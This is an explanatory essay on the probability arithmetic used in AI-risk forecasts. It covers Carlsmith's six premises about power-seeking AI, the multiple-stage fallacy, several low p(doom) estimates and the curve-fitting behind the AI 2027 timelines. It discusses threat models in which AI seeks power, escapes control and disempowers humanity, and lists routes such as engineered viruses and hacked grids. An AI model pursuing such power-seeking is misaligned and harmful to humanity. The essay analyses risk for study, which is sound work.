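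## Multiplying the steps of an argument, and probabilities near zero or one

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2070 or 2100 against the outcome, so some forecasters show their reasoning. They list the things that would all have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, put a probability on each, and multiply the probabilities. Someone who rejects the result can then look for the step they disagree with.

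The method rests on a rule of probability. For three events A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

When multiplying the steps of an argument, it is easy to forget that each step's probability should be estimated given that the earlier steps hold. Suppose that half of a factory's batches of light bulbs are perfect, and that in the other half every bulb is dead. If you buy ten bulbs from one batch, each has a 50% chance of working. The chance that all ten work is also 50%, because if the first bulb works, the batch is good and the other nine will work too. Multiplying the ten individual probabilities gives about 1 in 1,000, which is wrong because it treats the bulbs as independent.

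### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind about AI is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. The report considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how having power over people would affect those plans.

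Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, assigned his own probabilities to the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
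| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 69% |

Carlsmith's arithmetic is right, and he rounds the answer to about 5%. Most of his difference with Soares comes from premises 3 and 5. If he took Soares's numbers for those two and kept his own for the rest, he would get 27%.

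All six inputs are judgements. Carlsmith bases the 65% on his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion, and he invites readers to substitute their own forecasts. He gives premise 3 40% because he thinks a fully safe system would be very hard to build, but is much less sure about one that only has to behave well in the situations it encounters. For the 40% on premise 5, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of everyone losing power. He says he hasn't thought very much about the 95%.

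The premises are also only partly defined. The trillion-dollar threshold is measurable, but "strong incentives" and "much harder" are not, and Carlsmith says his wording isn't precise enough for a prediction market.

He tested how sensitive the result was to his inputs and got about 1% with low-end inputs and about 40% with high-end ones. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He reports these ranges in a footnote and the 5% estimate in the abstract.

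In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the six premises, so a reader can't tell what changed his mind. Raising the two 65% figures to 74%, the 80% to 91% and the two 40% figures to 46% is enough to reach 10%, and each increase is small enough that it wouldn't look like a change of position on its own. Someone who now regards the first two premises as settled can set both to 100%, keep the other four numbers, and get 9.9%.

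Rohin Shah, who reviewed the report for the Alignment Newsletter, put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided he had set premise 4 too low and moved to about 4%. He called the difference from Carlsmith's 5% tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. Shah, Carlsmith and Soares, who got 69%, all used the same formula, but their answers span a factor of about 20.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

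A long chain produces a low answer even when no single step looks pessimistic:

| Probability of each step | Three steps | Six steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Six steps that each seem probable, at 0.8, multiply to about 26%. At 0.6 each, they multiply to about 5%, so a person who knew nothing about AI would reach Carlsmith's estimate by answering "slightly more likely than not" six times.

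Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% would have meant a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win. Yudkowsky blames three mistakes:

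- People multiply probabilities that ignore the earlier steps. Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 at every stage, not a Trump who had just won four times.
- They leave out other routes to the same outcome.
- They avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so anyone who wants an event to look unlikely can keep adding steps.

A single upset doesn't discredit a method, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's other target, the programmer Jeff Kaufman, had multiplied probabilities and got a low chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional and that every alternative route people had suggested seemed much less likely. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends the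 method because thinking through the steps helps people avoid overoptimistic plans. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting contest that produced the first superforecasters, recalled that the best forecasters there used the method all the time.

So splitting a question into steps isn't a mistake in itself. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) ask whether their own chain is a trick. They concede that small probabilities are "nearly guaranteed" once a reader accepts its structure, and say it is therefore important to check whether the structure is valid. For Carlsmith's chain, that means checking for each of the three mistakes.

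#### Are the later steps high enough?

Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control and that people handle it badly. If so, premises 3, 4 and 5 each have an 80% chance of being true; if not, each has a 10% chance. Someone who looked at each premise separately would give it 45%, and multiplying the three together gives about 9%. But the chance that all three are true is half of 0.8³ plus half of 0.1³, or about 26%. The correct probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises being true, are 45%, 72% and 79%. They rise because each true premise is further evidence that AI is hard to control and handled badly.

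Carlsmith's numbers for these premises are 40%, 65% and 40%. He did condition premise 4 on the earlier ones, since he writes that it becomes a lot more likely once they hold. He gives premise 5 a lower probability partly because he thinks the world might respond effectively after a trillion-dollar disaster. Soares expects governments to fail to make use of any such warning. He points out that after Covid-19 they did not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, though it has few defenders and doubtful benefits. Carlsmith answers that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, provoked strong reactions. This part of the dispute is about how governments respond to disasters, for which there is a historical record, and no longer about multiplication.

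Carlsmith also doubts that all the premises share a hidden cause. For instance, how hard AI is to align has no obvious connection with how well governments respond. He thinks some arguments really are long chains, and gives the example of predicting that a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you on New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery.

#### Did the number of steps decide the answer?

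Soares observes that people who try to look reasonably uncertain at each of n steps end up with a total probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith also wrote a three-step version of his six-step argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and both versions gave about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't affect his estimate, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent.

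Soares's own answers are more informative. He gave 85%, 95% and 95% for the three-step version, which multiply to 77%, and then predicted that his quick numbers for six steps would give a lower result. They gave 69%, so the longer chain lowered his estimate by eight points even though he was on guard against this. But 69% is far above 1.6%, so a six-step chain doesn't necessarily produce a low figure.

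#### Which side gets the chain?

Carlsmith also restated his argument as a list of six ways in which humanity could escape, any one of which would be enough. This is the same calculation in reverse, so it gave a 95% chance of escaping. Soares replies that a fair test would make survival the outcome that requires every step to hold. One might say, for example, that for humanity to reach 2070 alive, we need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and competent researchers who care about it. Giving these conditions middling probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% and multiplying them yields a 22.5% chance of survival.

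Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive even if one or more of the three conditions fail. If the chance of surviving in that case is 30%, the total chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%. Soares doesn't endorse the 22.5%, but uses it to show that whichever outcome requires every condition to hold will look unlikely.

The same question applies to Carlsmith's chain. Almost any story of AI takeover includes premises 4, 5 and 6, but premises 2 and 3 are less essential. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, or release one by accident. For this reason, Carlsmith calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. He doubts that the missing routes account for more than half of the total risk. Even if they accounted for half, the total would be only about 10%.

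### Adding routes that overlap

The opposite error inflates the risk. Suppose someone lists ten ways an AI could defeat humanity, such as engineered viruses, hacked power grids, hired accomplices and mass persuasion, and gives each a 6% chance. Adding them up gives 60%, or 46% (1 − 0.94¹⁰) if they are treated as independent.

Both answers may be far too high, because every item on the list requires a powerful AI that wants to defeat humanity and has escaped control. Suppose the chance of such an AI is 20%, and each method would then work 30% of the time. Each method still has a 6% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 0.2 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or 19%. Adding more methods to the list can't raise the total above 20%.

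The methods may also fail together. A military that notices the AI's preparations, or engineers who cut power to its data centres, could stop several at once. The number of ways someone can imagine AI winning is therefore poor evidence of how likely it is to win. The same goes for the number of ways someone can imagine humans stopping it, if they all depend on somebody noticing in time.

### Three low estimates

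A review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached 2.6% through five safeguards that would all have to fail. The reviewer gave a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, 70% that present training methods produce safe ones anyway, 70% that researchers solve alignment if they don't, 60% that people shut AI down after a near miss, and 20% that it couldn't overpower humanity even then:

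0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

The reviewer says that each probability assumes the other safeguards have failed. But if ordinary training produced dangerous systems, that would suggest alignment is hard, so it is odd that the chance of solving it stays at 70%. Lowering that chance to 50% gives a result of 4.3%. If the chance of a shutdown also fell from 60% to 40%, because people were less likely to react well to a near miss after two safeguards had failed, the result would be 6.5%.

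The 2.6% covers only AI that escapes its makers' control. The reviewer puts the chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%, so the total would be near 10% on a broader definition of doom. The reviewer considers even 2.6% an outrageous risk to run.

Robins's 2025 calculation, in the version that ended at 2.76%, has a different problem. He first worked out a baseline of 30.63% from a flowchart of reasons why doom might not happen. Then he multiplied it by three "Bayes factors", numbers that say how strongly a piece of evidence should shift a belief. He used 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried too:

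0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0276

Bayes factors apply to odds, not to probabilities. A probability of 30.63% is odds of 0.44 to 1. Multiplying by the three factors gives odds of 0.04 to 1, or 3.8%. The error is small here, but it would be much larger for someone who started with a high probability. The three factors multiply to 0.09, so under Robins's formula nobody's answer could exceed 9%. A person who started at 99% would end at 8.9%, while the correct rule gives 90%.

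The inputs have weaknesses too. Robins justified the 0.2 with a figure of 0.12%, which he took as the superforecasters' average, but it was the average of only the sceptical group in the adversarial collaboration. Superforecasters also presumably know that earlier prophets of doom were wrong, so the 0.75 partly double-counts that reason. Without the 0.75, the correct rule gives 5.0%.

#### Bates's simulation

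The third estimate, 1.6%, comes from a simulation that Bates, who has a background in health economics, entered in a 2022 essay contest on AI risk. Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject questions modelled on Carlsmith's premises. The simulation picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The estimate assumes that somebody builds AGI, has no deadline, and leaves out disasters that people cause deliberately with AI.

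About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not under 3%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, an average that gives a lot of weight to very low values. The ordinary mean was several times higher, roughly in line with the contest sponsor's figure of 15%.

A simpler example with six steps shows where the gap comes from. Each step is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 100%, so the mean for each is 60%, and 0.6⁶ is 4.7%. In a simulation, a typical run has three steps at 20% and three at 100%, which gives 0.8%, both the median and the geometric mean. About two-thirds of runs come out below 1%. The arithmetic mean is still 4.7% because one run in 64 has no low steps and gives 100%, and a few others have one low step and give 20%.

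Bates is right that a high probability later in a chain can't make up for a low one earlier, because no probability is above 100%. Most runs will then fall below the mean.

It doesn't follow that the risk is 1.6%. If a bridge has a 60% chance of being sound and a 40% chance of having a hidden fault, and the fault would give it a 25% chance of collapsing when you cross, the median risk is zero. But your chance of falling is the mean, 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, and you need that figure when deciding whether to cross because you don't know whether the bridge is sound. The same is true for a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, or an economist whose growth model takes p(doom) as an input.

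The spread does help in deciding whether to investigate further. If the risk is either very low or very high, it is worth finding out which. Bates recommends this, and found that the answers on whether humans could contain a misbehaving AI best distinguished the safe simulated worlds from the dangerous ones.

Drawing the answers at random could also combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of containment, although people who are pessimistic about one tend to be pessimistic about the other. In the six-step example, suppose that half of the respondents say 20% at every step and half say 100%. If each person's answers stay together, half of the runs give 100% and the rest almost nothing, so the mean is 50% instead of 4.7%. Real answers are much less extreme, but mixing them probably lowered Bates's mean and made both very safe and very dangerous worlds look rarer than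 the respondents believed.

The geometric mean is also sensitive to answers near zero. A single answer of 0% would have made it zero, so Bates changed every 0% to 1%. Changing them to 0.1% instead would have lowered the headline figure but hardly affected the ordinary mean.

### Figures close to zero or one

The estimates so far lie between about 1% and 77%, but some well-known people give much more extreme ones. In lists of p(doom) values, LeCun's is less than 0.01%, with the explanation that doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. That comparison doesn't quite match the number, because the asteroid figure that Rowe and Beard quote is about 0.001% per century, a tenth of LeCun's upper limit. LeCun's figure also has no deadline.

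Yampolskiy's figure, whether 99.99% or 99.999999%, is for what happens eventually if people build superintelligence, since he believes nobody can control such a system forever. The number is less strange than it looks because it has no deadline. A constant 1% risk each year adds up to 99.3% over 500 years. But reaching 99.9999% would take nearly 1,400 years, with no improvement in safety to bring the yearly risk below 1%.

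#### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a precise definition leaves a problem that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability you want is:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

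In their example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. Multiplying these adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe. The total probability of catastrophe is therefore about 1,000 times the report's figure and hardly depends on it.

Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for a disaster involving black holes, but one of them gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Suppose the physics has only a one in a million chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the chance of disaster is one in a billion. The overall chance of disaster is then about 10⁻¹⁵, which is still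 very small but 10²⁵ times as large as 10⁻⁴⁰.

The formula gives these results for AI:

| Stated probability | Chance the argument is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 5.25% |
| 99.9999% | 5% | 50% | 97.5% |
| 99.9999% | 20% | 50% | 90% |

For the top row, the sum is 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0051, so a 5% doubt makes the risk about 50 times as large. At the other end, the sum is 0.999999 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.975, which raises the chance of survival from one in a million to one in 40. Ord and colleagues point out this symmetry. Doubt about an argument moves both very low and very high estimates towards the middle, but it barely changes a figure like Carlsmith's 5%.

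Error rates in published research help in judging whether 5% is a reasonable amount of doubt. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get. They treat this as a minimum, since many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues recommend assessing the background theory, the model built from it, and the calculation separately. For example, if an argument about AI had a 90% chance of resting on an adequate theory, a 90% chance of applying it adequately, and a 99% chance of correct arithmetic, the chance that all three hold would be about 80%, leaving 20% doubt.

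These numbers are guesses too, and the formula can easily become another piece of pseudo-quantification. When the stated risk is tiny, the result is roughly the product of two guesses, the probability that the argument is wrong and the risk if it is. The table shows what LeCun would have to believe to keep his estimate at 0.01%, not that he should raise it to 0.5%. If the risk would be 10% if his reasons were wrong, he would have to believe there is less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that they are. He could also argue that AI would be very unlikely to destroy humanity even if his reasons were wrong.

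A second argument can help if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Suppose a sceptic has two independent arguments that the risk is 0.01%, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. If the risk in that case is 10%, the overall risk is about 0.035%, compared with 0.5% with one argument. Two arguments that both assume AI systems will remain tools that people can switch off would lower it much less, because they could fail together. Yampolskiy could also use independent arguments to defend a figure above 97.5%.

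The correction also assumes that the stated figure leaves out the chance of error. If the person who gave the figure has already allowed for being wrong, the formula counts that doubt twice. Before correcting an extreme figure, one should ask that person whether it is the conclusion of an argument or what they believe after allowing for mistakes. Someone who has allowed for mistakes and still says 99.999999% is claiming that only about one in 100 million judgements made with equal confidence would be wrong.

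## Growth curves behind AI timelines

Forecasters often predict when AI will be able to do a job by choosing a formula that fits past progress and extending the curve until it reaches the level they think the job requires. Even when the past measurements are sound, the formula and the level are usually the forecaster's own choices. *AI 2027* is the best-known forecast of this kind, and its curve starts from data collected by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

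### METR's time horizon

METR measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is shorter. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

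A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do everything a person does in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people METR timed were new to each problem. On tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

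METR's horizon estimates have wide error bars. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For the next version, Opus 4.6, it estimated about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, getting from 5.3 to 66 hours takes more than 14 months, so the interval for this one model spans more than a year of progress. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. Understanding AI explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it hard to put an upper limit on its abilities.

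Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. Statistical choices also affect the estimates. METR (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in its analysis cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. If METR overestimates every human time by a factor of two, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true doubling time could still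 differ from the estimate if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

The doubling time also depends on which years you use. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Going from a one-hour horizon to one working month (167 hours) would take more than four years at the long-run rate but less than three at the 2025 rate.

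Multiplying a task's length by the same factor can add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate, rather than assume, how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In that range, a small gain in ability lengthens the time horizon a lot, so a growth rate measured there may be too fast for longer tasks. *AI 2027* started its curve at 15 minutes, which is within that range.

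By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that growth was still exponential for some capabilities, but that models were weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful.

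### The AI 2027 curve

In the timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast as a person and at one-thirtieth of the cost. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal reconstructed the model's equations from its code, since the write-up contained almost none.

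The simpler of the forecast's two methods starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic estimated that this would require a horizon of 1.5 months of human work (about 250 hours), and Lifland estimated 10 years (about 20,000 hours). Both forecasters gave about 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

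To get a formula for the superexponential curve, call the starting horizon H0, the length of the first doubling T0, and the reduction α. The doublings take T0, then T0(1 − α), then T0(1 − α)², and so on. Adding up n of them gives the time elapsed:

t = T0 × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Solving for the number of doublings gives:

n = ln(1 − αt/T0) / ln(1 − α)

Each doubling multiplies the horizon by two, so the horizon at time t is H0 × 2ⁿ, or:

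H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The central values were H0 = 15 minutes, T0 = 4.5 months and α = 0.1. These give an exponent of about −6.58, so the formula becomes 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.58, with t in months.

| Months from the start | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 40 | 120 hours | 470,000 hours |
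| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

After a year, the curves differ by 20 minutes, which is far too little to tell them apart given METR's error bars. After 40 months, one curve reaches three weeks of full-time work and the other reaches about 235 years.

The superexponential curve reaches infinity after T0/α, or 45 months, whatever the starting horizon, because the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into that period. If AI had started with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would reach Jurkovic's 250 hours after 45 months instead of 29. On the plain exponential, the same change would lengthen the wait from under 4 years to more than 17. A Reddit user who tried 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, which also includes slower curves, got a median arrival date of 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

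As titotal accepts, a formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a while. But there has to be some evidence for α, because the dates depend on it heavily:

| Reduction per doubling (α) | Months to 250 hours (Jurkovic) | Months to 20,000 hours (Lifland) | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain exponential) | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
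| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

The original simulation varied the length of the first doubling between runs but fixed α at 10% and the starting horizon at 15 minutes. The steep curve also hides most of the disagreement between the two forecasters. Their required horizons differ by a factor of 80, which puts their dates 28 months apart on an exponential curve but only 8 months apart when α is 10%.

The authors gave several reasons to expect growth to speed up. METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, compared with 7 months since 2019. But a one-off change to a faster exponential or a temporary boost from new training methods would look the same. They also suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week, because it requires fewer new skills. That matches an α of 10%, since 0.9⁶ is about a half, but "twice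 as easy" is itself a guess. titotal doubts the claim, partly because AI can learn from far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

Another of their reasons supported the opposite conclusion. The authors noted that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them. If an old model waited seven months for release and a new one waited one month, the two were finished six months further apart than their release dates suggest, so progress was slower than it looked. The authors removed this argument.

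### What titotal found in the code

The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, and it applies this to every curve, so even the "exponential" one grows faster than exponentially. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, it implied that research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. (The rounded speeds in the critique, 0.6 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, give 83%.) Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The authors had set the 2025 speed to 1.1 to match that estimate, without noticing that their formula made earlier research slower than research with no AI help.

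The authors preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins by estimating when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. The write-up shows an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, with a ceiling the authors chose. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fit put it barely above the existing scores. Lifland replied that such a low ceiling makes no sense because known solutions score twice as high. He is right, but it means the ceiling came from outside the data.

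The simulation did not use the fitted curve. The curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, but the code used dates the forecasters had typed in. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland said the fit had "informed" these dates. titotal originally accused the write-up of a falsehood for omitting the dates, then found them in one of its tables and apologized.

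Lifland confirmed that the curve in a widely shared graph of the forecast didn't come from the timelines model and was only meant to give a rough sense of it. The graph's caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier, although the model used 10%. The graph also left out the two oldest AI models, which would have made the fit look worse.

People nevertheless used the graph to test the forecast. In a discussion started by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a reader called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon strong evidence against the superexponential model because the line on the graph reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. But without the extra speed-up from AI research, both the exponential and superexponential versions of the formula give about 28 minutes for August 2025, and the superexponential reaches only about an hour by December. GPT-5 was therefore well below the line on the graph but close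 to the formula's value, and its score doesn't favor either curve.

titotal's most general objection concerns the shortage of data. METR's original record had 11 points. titotal fitted the superexponential formula to them and then fitted another curve, in which growth speeds up more gently. Each has three adjustable numbers, and the difference in fit is negligible. By 2030, however, one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves that titotal drew, each with a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the data, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The "never" curve levels off at 10 hours, a ceiling that titotal calls arbitrary and doesn't endorse.

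#### The authors' reply

Lifland, replying for himself and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, awarded titotal a $500 bounty. He apologized for the graph, promised to explain that the "exponential" case wasn't purely exponential and that the RE-Bench dates were adjusted by hand, and agreed that the RE-Bench step could plausibly be removed. He first wrote that the criticisms wouldn't change their median much, but later added that they plausibly would.

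He defended the rest, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from 1-day tasks to 10-day tasks, so growth should speed up eventually. He conceded that the choice of formula was "fairly arbitrary" but found titotal's gentler curve less plausible. He wrote that if you are confident that horizon growth doesn't speed up on its own, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 falls a lot but stays above 10%.

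Lifland also argued that a forecaster shouldn't leave out an important factor just because nobody has good data on it. That is reasonable, since using a plain exponential also means assuming a value for α, which is zero. But if nobody knows α, the forecaster should run the model with a range of values. Lifland's updated version did this, and its medians were 2029 and 2030.

### Revisions up to August 2026

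The authors replaced the original model in December 2025 and have revised their forecasts several times since.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario |
| June 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians of 2029 and 2030, depending on the method |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
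| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 (all authors) |

These dates aren't directly comparable. The scenario's March 2027 date was part of a plausible story, not any author's median. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than a superhuman coder. A company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August the authors also realized that some of them had been assuming nothing would deliberately slow AI down, while their documents implied an allowance for slowdowns. All their forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

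*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why the forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR published new data, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time, lowering the required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months, so perhaps a third of the revision came from his new opinion about what an automated coder would need.

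*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) names two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. The first is that it's unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second is that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. Both were central to titotal's earlier critique.

### The coding-uplift model

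Their new favourite method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and a required uplift of 20x for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

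That leads to May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 |

The choice of threshold, which was a problem with time horizons, matters little here. Raising it from 20x to the 32x in the full model adds less than four months. The result depends much more on present uplift, which ought to be measurable but nobody has measured well. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees put it at 4x on average. A METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. The forecast is 44 months with an uplift of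 1.04x and 13 months with the survey's 4x.

The doubling time also comes from the survey. Employees' estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to about 3.5 months, because Anthropic's latest model was ahead of the long-term trend, and then to 5, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. He points out that employees' exaggeration doesn't affect the estimate if they always exaggerate equally. But if the 1.25x was accurate and the true figure for the 4x was only 2x, uplift minus 1 doubled twice in the period, rather than the 3.6 times implied by the survey answers. His adjusted doubling time would then be 6.3 months instead of 3.5, and an automated coder would be about 27 months away.

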